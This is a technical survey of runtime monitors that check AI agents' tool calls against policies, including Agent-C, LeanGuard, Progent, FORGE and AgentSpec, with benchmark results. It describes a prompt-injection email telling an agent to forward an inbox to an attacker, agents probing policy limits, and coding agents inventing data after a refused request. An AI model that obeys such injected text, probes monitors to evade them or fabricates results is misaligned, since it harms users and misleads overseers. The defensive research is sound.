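He et al. tested four models on τ²-bench and on 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long, multi-step jobs. The selected Toolathlon tasks involve files, documents and a command line. The models had the rules only in their prompts. Each table cell gives raw utility, then conforming success, with conformance in brackets.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
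|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48% → 34% (64%) | 27% → 20% (86%) | 12% → 2% (42%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% → 28% (58%) | 38% → 34% (90%) | 14% → 2% (51%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% → 30% (58%) | 39% → 32% (89%) | 16% → 5% (56%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% → 52% (82%) | 54% → 46% (88%) | 30% → 12% (56%) |

Violations disqualified the largest share of successful runs on the long tasks. In one such task, Gemini 3 Flash used two calls to list a set of machine-learning experiments and write the best result to a file. It broke rules requiring it to inspect the workspace before writing and to read the file back afterwards. Breaking these rules of careful practice does not mean that the file was wrong.

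In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) ran unguarded agents five times on each task in four of MANTRA's domains. The table shows pass^5, with standard errors of 5 to 8 points.

| Model | Operations | *Sneaky Sasquatch* | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 60% | 53% | 21% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 49% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 23% | 55% |

An agent's score can depend heavily on the measure. On *Sneaky Sasquatch*, GPT-5.4 mini passed 71% of single attempts. It passed 95% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 49% in all five, a measure called pass^5. On AgentOrca's bank tasks, Qwen3.6 27B reached a pass^5 of 82% and the older Qwen3 8B reached 37%. On its healthcare tasks, they reached 87% and 23%.

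All of these models are smaller or older than the best of late 2026. More capable models may still do worse on tasks with many rules than on tasks with few. *LexiCon*, a planning benchmark, found that even reasoning models such as GPT-5 did worse as the number of constraints on the order of events grew.

### When the evaluator is wrong

*SOP-Bench* (2025), a separate benchmark from SOPBench, tests agents on industrial procedures. Human experts wrote the procedures, ran the tool code and checked the data. But Anand and colleagues found a gap in the benchmark's scoring program while testing MENTOR, their system for checking tool calls.

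In the patient-intake tasks, the agent looks up facts such as whether the patient's insurance is valid and passes the results to `registerPatient`. The benchmark's version of that tool ignores its arguments and returns the correct stored answer. The scorer checks only what the tools return, so an agent can submit false information and still pass. This happened in 68% of the runs scored as successful for an unguarded Qwen3 and 48% of those for Llama 3.1. Anand and colleagues left the benchmark out of their main results.

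A language model can judge conversations against the whole written policy, including rules that nobody has formalised. Sankar and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B to judge their τ²-bench runs this way. It flagged 131 of the 1,346 conversations run without enforcement (9.7%). They also replayed the runs without enforcement through their formal policy and found forbidden calls that changed data in 28 of 1,390 conversations (2.0%). The 2.0% figure is a lower bound because a replay cannot show whether the customer had consented.

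To find out why the two measures differ, they audited 88 conversations that the judge had flagged even though their monitor, LeanGuard, had approved every call. The judge had objected to 97 calls:

| Judge's objection | Calls |
|---|---|
| No consent, although the monitor had a matching confirmation on record | 38 |
| The facts did not allow the call, although the monitor's data showed that they did | 22 |
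| The agent handled the customer's requests in the wrong order | 14 |
| The agent should not have transferred the customer to a human | 11 |
| No consent, for an action that needs no confirmation under the formal policy | 7 |
| Other | 5 |

The judge was wrong about many of these calls. For example, it objected to 18 activations of roaming although the simulator had recorded that the phone was abroad. It also objected to the order in which the agent handled a customer's requests, which the written policy does not regulate. Premature transfers to a human, however, are a real gap in the formal policy. The largest group of calls is harder to settle because a third model had produced the confirmations from the dialogue and sometimes got them wrong, for example by recording an approval without the payment limit that the customer had set.

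Violation rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. In their replay, Sankar and colleagues counted only calls that ran and changed data, whereas He and colleagues counted any broken rule, including failure to make a required lookup. This probably explains much of the gap between the 2.0% above and the 18% to 42% of airline tasks in which He and colleagues found a violation, although the models also differed.

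### What makes a comparison unfair

Studies of enforcement usually compare a guarded agent with an unconstrained baseline. If a study uses the same formal rules to block calls and to grade the results, the guarded agent gets a perfect score by construction. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge this for LeanGuard. Their judge, which applied the written policy independently, still flagged 5.6% to 6.5% of the guarded conversations.

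Using the same rules for enforcement and grading can also make the baseline look worse than it is. The formal version of the airline's cancellation rule by He and colleagues accepts only a call to one particular checking tool, so an unguarded agent that read the flight dates and correctly worked out that the customer had not yet flown would count as breaking the rule. It is fairer to grade with separately written rules. Anand and colleagues did this when they tested MENTOR on MANTRA. Claude Opus 5 had written the rules that MENTOR enforced, and GPT-5.4 had written the checks that graded it.

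When the rules are finalized also matters. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. The corrections presumably made the rules more accurate, but they also fitted the rules to the test tasks, and new customers might expose other mistakes. Sankar and colleagues fixed their policy before the experiment. Anand and colleagues tested a rule generator that learns from sample tasks, and they excluded those tasks from the evaluation.

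Extra attempts can account for part of a gain. The system from He and colleagues could revise each plan up to eight times, while the baseline did not plan at all. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 with their system and $0.32 without it. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 mini, writing an unverified plan raised conforming success from 34% to 44%. A fairer baseline would plan and revise with the same budget, but without the verifier.

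The baseline's settings can matter even more. On the same 114 retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a raw utility of 54% in He and colleagues' tests, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B reached 83% in Sankar and colleagues'. He and colleagues set reasoning effort to low and had each model simulate its own customer. Sankar and colleagues let the agents reason at length and used Qwen3.8-27B as the customer. These settings are a likelier explanation for the gap than a real advantage for the small model. Baselines can also vary within a study. In MENTOR, an unguarded Qwen3 8B had a pass^5 of 45% on the operations tasks in one table and 28% in another, a difference as large as many of the gains that enforcement studies report.

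## How can a tool call be checked against the rules before it runs?

The simplest runtime monitors are a few lines of Python that check a single proposed call. Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, uses an SMT solver to check the agent's whole trace.

### Rules about a trace

Developers write Agent-C's rules with five predicates. In the table, *P* and *Q* are tools, and φ and ψ are conditions on the calls.

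| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Forall(P, φ)` | Every call to *P* satisfies φ. |
| `Exists(P, φ)` | At least one call to *P* satisfies φ. |
| `Before(P, φ, Q, ψ)` | If the agent calls *P* and φ holds, it has already made a call to *Q* that satisfies ψ. |
| `After(P, φ, Q, ψ)` | If the agent calls *P* and φ holds, it later makes a call to *Q* that satisfies ψ. |
| `Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ)` | The agent makes a call to *P* that satisfies φ, and later a call to *Q* that satisfies ψ. |

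An agent that calls no tools satisfies `Before` and `After` but violates `Exists` and `Seq`. Developers can also combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not".

A condition can compare arguments, refer to the output of an earlier call, or look up a fact in the database. The tools' developers supply small read-only functions for these lookups, such as one that reports whether a payment method matches the one on an order. Agent-C runs the relevant functions just before the call and assumes that no other process changes the database between the lookup and the call. Because a condition cannot refer to the output of a call that has not run yet, a rule can require the agent to request a receipt after a refund, but it cannot require the receipt tool to succeed.

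### From rules to a solver query

Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic. Let *T<sub>t</sub>* be the tool that the agent calls at position *t* in the trace. Then `Before(P, φ, Q, ψ)` becomes

$$\forall t:\ \big(T_t = P \wedge \varphi\big) \Rightarrow \exists s < t:\ \big(T_s = Q \wedge \psi\big),$$

and `After` is the same with *s* > *t*. For the authentication rule, *P* is `get_order_details` and *Q* is one of the two tools that identify a customer. The condition φ is simply "true", and ψ says that *Q* returned the owner of the order and not an error.

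The trace becomes a formula too, which states the tool, arguments, database facts and output at each position so far. When the model proposes a call *c*, Agent-C adds it to the trace τ and asks the solver Z3 whether

$$[\![\tau \text{ followed by } c]\!] \ \wedge\ \Psi$$

is satisfiable, where Ψ is the specification. The first part fixes the positions up to *c* and leaves the later ones open. The solver therefore looks for any continuation of the trace that would satisfy all the rules. Agent-C allows the call if one exists and blocks it otherwise. Requiring every continuation to satisfy the rules would be far too strict, because an agent could nearly always break some rule later. Successive queries differ by only one event, so the solver can reuse much of its earlier work.

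Kamath and colleagues describe a run in which a customer, Aarav Anderson, wants to exchange two tea kettles from order #W4316152. The agent, Qwen3-8B, tried to look up the order straight away. The authentication rule then applies as follows:

| Position | Proposed call | Can the trace still satisfy the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `get_order_details("#W4316152")` | No. The rule needs an earlier identification, and nothing comes before position 0. | Blocked |
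| 0 | `find_user_id_by_name_zip("Aarav", "Anderson", "19031")` | Yes. The rule does not restrict this call. | Runs and returns Anderson's user ID |
| 1 | `get_order_details("#W4316152")` | Yes. The call at position 0 returned the order's owner. | Runs |

Agent-C rejected the first proposed call but did not choose its replacement. In its next round of reasoning, the model inferred that it had to identify the customer first. It did so and then completed the exchange, so the trace contains two calls in the right order.

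In another test, Sophia Hernandez identified herself correctly and asked to return a laptop from someone else's order. The identification was in the trace, but its output did not match the order's owner, so Agent-C blocked the lookup. The model eventually transferred her to a human.

### Regenerating a blocked call

With an open-weight model, Agent-C controls generation and can discard part of a call:

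1. The model writes the tool's name, within a grammar for tool calls.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes only that argument and generates it again.
3. When the call is complete, Agent-C runs the database lookups and queries the solver.
4. If the solver finds no valid continuation, Agent-C backtracks to the point before the tool's name, and the model writes a new call.

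When Agent-C resamples, it penalises the choices that led to the violation. Without this penalty, the Qwen3 models would tend to repeat the same call, because the experiments ran them at a temperature of zero.

A commercial model returns only finished text, so when a call breaks a rule, Agent-C has to discard the whole call and send the full prompt again. This reprompting gives the same guarantee as backtracking but wastes more tokens. Kamath and colleagues tested both methods with Qwen3-8B. On retail tasks, Agent-C discarded an average of 18 tokens per step with backtracking and 257 with reprompting. On airline tasks, it discarded 23 and 498. Tasks also succeeded more often with backtracking (42.1% against 36.5% in retail, and 39.3% against 36.7% in airline).

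Agent-C limits the number of attempts. If none produces an acceptable call, it inserts a call to `emit_error`, a tool that only records possible reasons for the failure. The model receives these reasons before its next attempt. No rule mentions `emit_error`, so the trace still complies, but the call does not advance the task. A solver query that times out after two minutes also counts as a rejection.

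Kamath and colleagues proved that if a trace complies with the specification and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace with that call added also complies. The theorem covers only what the trace records, which may differ from what happened. For example, the airline and retail policies require the customer's consent before certain changes. Agent-C represents consent as an earlier call to `action_confirmed`, a tool added for this purpose. But the model calls this tool itself, and the formal rule checks only that the call exists. A model that misread the customer's reply could therefore record consent the customer never gave.

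### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 165 ordinary tasks in τ-bench and on 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Their "utility" is what He and colleagues call "conforming success". The conformance figures in the table are for unconstrained agents, and Agent-C raised all of them to 100%.

| Model | Conformance, ordinary tasks (retail, airline) | Conformance, adversarial tasks (retail, airline) | Conforming success, retail | Conforming success, airline |
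|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0%, 70.0% | 23.5%, 47.1% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9%, 71.3% | 70.6%, 78.4% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The overall conformance figures, 77.4% for Claude and 83.7% for GPT-5, are averages over the ordinary and adversarial tasks. Claude's figure is lower because it handled adversarial customers badly. It carried out the whole harmful request in 29.4% of the adversarial retail tasks, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5, but neither model ever did so with Agent-C.

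The preprint and conference abstracts give different figures for overall conforming success. In the preprint's abstract, it rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. In the conference abstract, it rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, which matches the averages of the results in the table. Both sets show gains of between three and five percentage points. Some of the gain may come from tasks that the unconstrained agent also finished, but by breaking a rule.

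For open-weight models, the comparison included two other ways of blocking calls. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against the written policy. AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a rule language. Each cell gives conformance and then conforming success on the ordinary tasks.

| Enforcement | Qwen3-32B, retail | Qwen3-32B, airline | Qwen3-8B, retail | Qwen3-8B, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
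| None | 37.7%, 25.5% | 35.3%, 17.3% | 23.5%, 11.3% | 34.7%, 12.0% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1%, 9.6% | 69.4%, 17.0% | 69.2%, 7.2% | 65.8%, 16.8% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1%, 37.4% | 79.3%, 38.7% | 85.8%, 29.4% | 65.3%, 26.7% |
| Agent-C | 100%, 53.3% | 100%, 35.8% | 100%, 42.1% | 100%, 39.3% |

The weaker models gained far more from Agent-C than Claude and GPT-5 did. Conforming success at least doubled in all four columns. DynaGuard made violations rarer, but in retail, agents using it completed fewer tasks properly than agents with no enforcement. In the tea kettle conversation, for instance, it rejected many calls but still let the agent look up the order without identifying the customer.

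AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C in one column, and its lower conformance elsewhere may partly reflect how Kamath and colleagues encoded the policies. AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary Python functions, so a developer could probably write one that queries the database, although Kamath and colleagues say that systems like AgentSpec cannot express conditions on the state of the tools.

Agent-C also takes longer. Tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds, compared with 333 without enforcement and 409 with AgentSpec.

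### Checks written in ordinary code

Many rules can be checked without a solver, using only the proposed call and the database. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four such checks, or gates, for τ²-bench's airline agent. Each is a Python function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject" with a reason. One blocks cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flown segments rule out. The others cover baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not read.

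These gates raised the agent's success rate on the benchmark, which grades the final state of the database. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs with new random seeds showed almost the same gain. The gates help because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even a forbidden one. Without gates, 78% of the agent's failures left the database in the wrong state with no tool reporting an error. When a gate blocks a forbidden change, the database stays intact and the agent learns that something is wrong. On the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller experiment that was not repeated.

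In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. The gate reads the facts from the database, so the false information does not affect its decision. Agents with gates solved this task in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them solved it in at most 1 of 16.

Reddy and colleagues also audited each gate against the benchmark's reference solutions. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but the reference solutions make 40 of them, so a deterministic check can be consistently wrong.

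Their gates also "fail open", meaning that if a gate crashes, the call goes ahead. This keeps a programming error from blocking legitimate calls, but it makes the gates unsuitable for hard constraints, because an input that crashes a gate would also disable it. Agent-C instead lets a call through only if the solver returns a positive answer.

Gates add little where the tools already enforce the rules. Many of the retail tools in τ²-bench reject forbidden calls themselves, and on eight retail tasks the success rate was 57.8% with gates and 62.5% without them. The difference could be due to chance, and a bug in one gate explains much of it. A developer who controls the tools can often put the check inside them.

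AgentSpec adds a structure around such functions. A rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and the response if they all hold. The refund rule could look like this:

```
rule @refund_destination
trigger return_delivered_order_items
check !is_permitted_payment_method
enforce stop
end
```

When a tool call breaks a rule, the system can respond in four ways: stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. Only stopping the agent guarantees that the forbidden call won't run, regardless of what the user or the model decides. Asking the user, for example, lets the call run if the user agrees.

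Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules written for those hazards, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, so it can water a houseplant but cannot pour water on a laptop. The rules were less exact for an agent that runs Python code. They flagged 333 programs, and the researchers let 58 of these run after inspecting them and finding them harmless.

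### Permissions that change during a task

The right restrictions sometimes depend on the user's request. An agent doesn't need to send any emails if the user only wants a summary of them, but it may need to for another request. This matters for defending against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a list of permissions for each request. Each entry allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Entries that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no entry allows. The model can revise the list as the agent learns more, which creates a new risk that a hidden instruction could lead the model to add a permission.

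Progent uses Z3 to control these revisions. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that the list *P* allows. A new list *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

To test this, the solver searches for a tool and arguments that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. If it finds such a combination, the revision is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a predefined rule.

In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the list of allowed tool calls permits only a search for that email. Alice wants a summary of recent emails sent to her on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs approval to expand the allowed list to include reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending a Slack message. Once the agent has found the right Slack account, the allowed list narrows to permit messages to that account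 only, and Z3 confirms that this change needs no approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this instruction leads the model to add permission to send email, the change is an expansion, so the approver can refuse it.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first list alone reduced it to 2.5%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore contributed nothing to the results, which reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the permissions.

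Progent's entries refer only to the current call. To enforce the retail authentication rule, the list could leave out `get_order_details` until the agent has identified the customer, but adding it would then be an expansion. The refund rule fits better because the list can narrow the refund tool to the permitted payment methods after the agent looks up an order. However, a language model writes both the list and its revisions, so it might omit the restriction. For rules that must hold in every task, Progent also accepts a fixed list written by people, which the model's list cannot override.

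### Rules about where information came from

Some rules depend on what influenced a call. Emailing an outside address may be harmless if the text comes from a public document, but not if the agent has read a confidential file and a document containing an attacker's instructions. Checking the call's arguments alone may not distinguish these cases.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record this history as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge leads from one event to another that may depend on it. Their system, FORGE, takes rules in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database research. These rules block the dangerous email:

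```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Secret(x)  :- SensitiveInput(x).
Secret(x)  :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).
Deny(x)    :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), Secret(x).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Under the second line, an event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event. Because the rule refers to itself, it covers chains of dependencies of any length. Suppose event 3 returns an outside vendor's document, event 5 returns a confidential file, and event 6 is the email. The email depends on both results, so it is tainted and secret, and the last rule denies it. A denial overrides any rule that allows the call, and if no rule applies, the developer's default applies. In the core language, evaluation on a finite set of facts always finishes, so the monitor always gets an answer.

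The graph can also cover several agents. In one test, five agents worked together to assess the side effects of medicines, and some of them needed approval before querying a database of drug labels. Without enforcement, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. Another policy prevents the coding assistant in VS Code, a popular code editor, from publishing code until security scans have covered every recent edit, so a scan that ran before the last edit does not count.

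On τ²-bench, Palumbo and colleagues averaged the results of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. GPT-5.2 gained the most in the airline domain, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The median check took less than a millisecond.

The trade-off was harder for prompt injection. Any part of a language model's output may depend on anything it has read, so FORGE links each new message to all earlier messages in the model's input. Once the agent reads one untrusted document, all its later actions are tainted. The table shows three configurations of a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. All three also repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results, itself a simple defence.

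| Policy | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No enforced policy | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Each action and its target must have an acceptable origin | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The last policy checks whether the user requested the action and where its target came from, so it can allow a legitimate payment even after the agent has read an untrusted web page. The agent completed almost twice as many tasks under this policy as under the stricter one, but far fewer than with no enforced policy. The benchmark sometimes counted an attack as successful even when every call it needed had been blocked. Without those cases, the attack success rate under the last policy was 0.2%. The remaining successful attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

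FORGE's guarantee, like LeanGuard's, depends on full coverage of the agent's actions and on accurate facts. Accuracy is hard to ensure for some of the airline rules, which depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling. FORGE has to extract that reason from the conversation before Datalog can use it.

*Tether*, published in November 2026, uses a policy language embedded in Lean. Each rule matches a type of action, tests a condition on the current state, and returns "allow" or "deny". Developers can label data by sensitivity and combine several policies into one. Winston, Winston and Just (2026) used a solver to check the preconditions of tool calls on τ-bench.

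The main systems differ in what their rules can take into account and in what happens to a call that no rule covers:

| System | Form of a rule | What a rule can take into account | A call that no rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Predicates on the order and content of calls | Earlier calls, their outputs and the database | Runs |
| Reddy and colleagues' gates | A Python function | The proposed call and the database | Runs |
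| AgentSpec | A trigger, conditions and a response | The user's request, earlier steps and the proposed action | Runs |
| Progent | A permission with conditions on the arguments | The proposed call | Does not run |
| FORGE | Datalog clauses | Messages, calls and results, and how they depend on one another | Follows the developer's default |

### Required later steps and dead ends

Agent-C can detect that an agent has not met an `After` rule but cannot fix this, because a monitor cannot issue the missing call. For example, if the agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C lets it open a file because the agent could still close it later. If the agent then tries to finish without closing it, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace, after which no more calls can occur, and queries the solver again. The formula is now unsatisfiable, so the session ends with an error status and the file stays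 open. Kamath and colleagues' theorem about complete sessions covers only those that end without this error.

A monitor that can run actions itself may handle missing calls better. AgentSpec can run a predefined action when a task ends, so a developer could have it close any open files. This works only when the developer knows in advance what the missing call would be.

The agent can also reach a dead end, where the rules forbid every way of finishing. Agent-C avoids some dead ends because its query considers possible continuations. Suppose a second rule forbids closing files after the agent calls `lock`. If a file is open and the agent proposes `lock`, no continuation can satisfy both rules, so Agent-C blocks the call until the agent has closed the file. A monitor that looked only for violations that had already happened would allow the call.

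But the solver can assume any result for a future call. Suppose that an agent must close every case it opens, and may close one only after a supervisor approves. The solver allows the agent to open a case because the supervisor could approve closing it. If the supervisor refuses, the agent can't close the case as required.

Other dead ends break no rule. Suppose an agent may modify an order only once, and a customer wants to change two items. If the agent's first call changes only one item, the monitor allows it because the call is legal, but must then block the second change. The customer's request can no longer be completed, yet the solver does not flag the first call, because stopping after it satisfies the specification.

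An agent may not find a compliant plan even when one exists. On one airline task in Reddy and colleagues' tests, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which didn't look for a compliant plan and failed all five attempts.

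## What should happen after a call is blocked?

After a monitor blocks a call, the agent still has a task to finish, and if it learns only that the call did not run, it often tries again. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench. When their monitor, LeanGuard, denied a call without giving a reason, the agent repeated the same call on its next attempt 30% of the time. The 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions.

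An agent can keep repeating blocked calls until it runs out of steps. Anand and colleagues describe a run in which DynaGuard, the language-model judge from the previous section, blocked 50 calls in a row because it wrongly required the agent to get the customer's confirmation before looking anything up. The agent, Gemma 4, cycled through the same three lookups until it reached its step limit.

### Why agents repeat a failed call

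One cause is that the failed call stays in the model's context, where the model tends to copy it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the model read the error message. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found most of the same increase, so the call's presence in the context accounted for 83% of the effect.

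This explains why an instruction not to repeat failed calls made no difference. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again was even worse, because the same context led the model to the same call. Replacing the call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the effect. A mask that stopped the decoder from producing the exact same text also worked. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in larger models, so these figures may be a poor guide to frontier models.

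The position of the message matters in larger models too. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied ordinary tool errors in 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they removed the failed call and described the error in the user's earlier message. Llama 3.1 8B kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. Even with the added sentence "Do not call any tool again", it stopped in none of 60 cases. When the note came in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60. Other models gained little from this format, and one did slightly worse.

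Woo and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models as coding agents on tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. Without the note, the agents reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs, and in 5 they wrote a results file with invented data. With the note, they reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented no data. The test was small, but it shows that an agent may respond to a refusal by inventing data, which a monitor of tool calls might not detect.

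### Four ways to respond

Suppose the retail agent again proposes to refund the tablet to the Mastercard instead of the original gift card. The system could respond in any of these ways:

| Response | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | The agent learns only that the call did not run. |
| Explanation | The agent also receives the rule about the original payment method. |
| Suggested next step | The agent also receives a permitted call, with the gift card as the destination. |
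| Automatic repair | The system changes the destination to the gift card itself. |

The main argument for refusing a call without explanation is security. *KAIJU* (2026) warns that an agent under an attacker's influence can use explanations to find the limits of a policy and then try rephrased commands or other tools. Its design therefore returns only a generic failure. Withholding the explanation matters most for incomplete rules, such as a filter that looks for dangerous patterns in shell commands. An attacker gains little from knowing a complete rule about refunds, because every new call has to pass the same check.

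When *AgentVisor* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, blocks a call, it returns a structured explanation with the violated rule, the reason, the conditions a new call must meet and what the agent may still try to achieve. The agent then gets one corrected attempt, which it runs immediately. Enforcing a hard constraint would require checking that attempt too.

Explaining why a call was blocked may not be enough if the agent can't work out what to do instead. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested this on 50 text-adventure games. The model wrote a short plan, and a validator rejected the plan if any command in it was impossible. The model had four attempts per game.

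| Feedback after a rejection | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 14 of 50 solved | 8 of 50 solved |
| Location of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus up to 12 permitted commands | 36 | 29 |

Almost all of the gain came from the list of permitted commands. Whether it was presented as prose or as structured data made almost no difference. A program can list every permitted command in a game, but a refund or booking tool may accept an unlimited range of arguments.

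### How LeanGuard decides

LeanGuard's policies are programs in Lean, the proof assistant described earlier. They contain three kinds of rules. A permit places a call in an authorised class. A requirement adds a condition that the call must also meet. A forbid blocks a call outright. LeanGuard's decision is

$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p \in P} p \ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{r \in R} r \ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{f \in F} \neg f \ \wedge\ \text{no error},$$

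where *P*, *R* and *F* are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call. At least one permit must hold, so LeanGuard denies any call that the policy does not mention. No permit can override an unmet requirement. The Mastercard refund has a permit, because the return tool is one of the agent's tools, but it fails the requirement on payment methods.

Rules can refer to the past through three operators:

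- `PREVIOUS` means that a condition held at the preceding event.
- `ONCE` means that a matching event happened earlier, such as a successful identification.
- `SINCE` means that a condition has held continuously since some earlier event. For example, the customer may have approved a change and not withdrawn the approval since.

Each operator can have a time limit and can apply to a single customer, conversation or order. "The previous lookup" can therefore mean the previous lookup of this order, even if the agent has since looked up other orders.

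The "no error" condition is necessary because missing data could otherwise make a rule true. Suppose a rule requires that an order is *not* cancelled, and the order's status is missing. A checker might treat "cancelled" as false and allow the call. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and denies the call.

LeanGuard also records an allowed call before the tool runs. If a payment tool times out, the payment may or may not have gone through, and the agent may try again. If a rule allows only one payment, LeanGuard blocks the second attempt because it has already recorded the first.

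The checker could contain a bug, so Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of its rules separately, in linear temporal logic. The standard operators of this logic, "next", "eventually" and "until", refer to later points in time. LeanGuard's history lists the newest event first, so moving forward through the list means going back in time. `PREVIOUS` therefore corresponds to "next", `ONCE` to "eventually" and `SINCE` to "until". Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every rule and every possible history, the checker returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the formula. They then extended the proof to the full decision, including errors. Lean checks these proofs when a developer builds the policy, so LeanGuard does not need a new proof for each call.

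### Refusal with and without feedback

With feedback turned on, LeanGuard returns the rules the call broke, along with a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The table compares task success with no monitor, with refusals alone and with feedback. A recovered action is a blocked action that the agent carried out after meeting the missing requirement.

| Model | No monitor | Bare refusal | Feedback | Recovered actions, bare refusal → feedback |
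|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 5 → 5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% | 8 → 13 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 9 → 12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 9 → 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% | 3 → 10 |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% | 34 → 48 |

Refusals without feedback reduced task success by 3.8 points, a statistically significant drop. Refusals with feedback reduced it by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two could also be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that feedback helps agents recover. With feedback, the share of denied actions that agents recovered rose from 5.5% to 9.1%, and the share of denials followed by the same call fell from 30% to 22%.

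The largest model did worse with feedback than with bare refusals, but probably not because of the feedback. It solved 43 tasks with bare refusals that it failed with feedback, and in 35 of those failures the agent never received a denial. Each model attempted each task once per setting with a simulated customer, so conversations could differ by chance.

### Repairing a call with a proof

Some blocked calls need only a different argument. Suppose an account has a budget of 100 units, of which 60 are already spent. The agent proposes to spend 70 more, which would bring the total to 130. If the task allows a smaller amount, changing 70 to 40 repairs the call by bringing the total to 100.

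LeanGuard's repair tool searches for such changes without using a language model. Let *x* be the proposed arguments and *C* a finite list of alternatives. The tool looks for an *x*′ in *C* such that

$$\text{EditOK}(x, x') \ \wedge\ D(x') = \text{allow},$$

where *D* is LeanGuard's decision and EditOK defines which changes preserve the user's intent. It tries up to 32 alternatives in order of preference and returns the first one that it can prove the policy allows. If it finds none, a permitted change may still exist outside the list.

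Sankar and colleagues ran this search on the 1,613 policy denials from their τ²-bench experiment:

| What the agent needed to do | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use one of its own tools instead | 534 |
| Take an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change an argument | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
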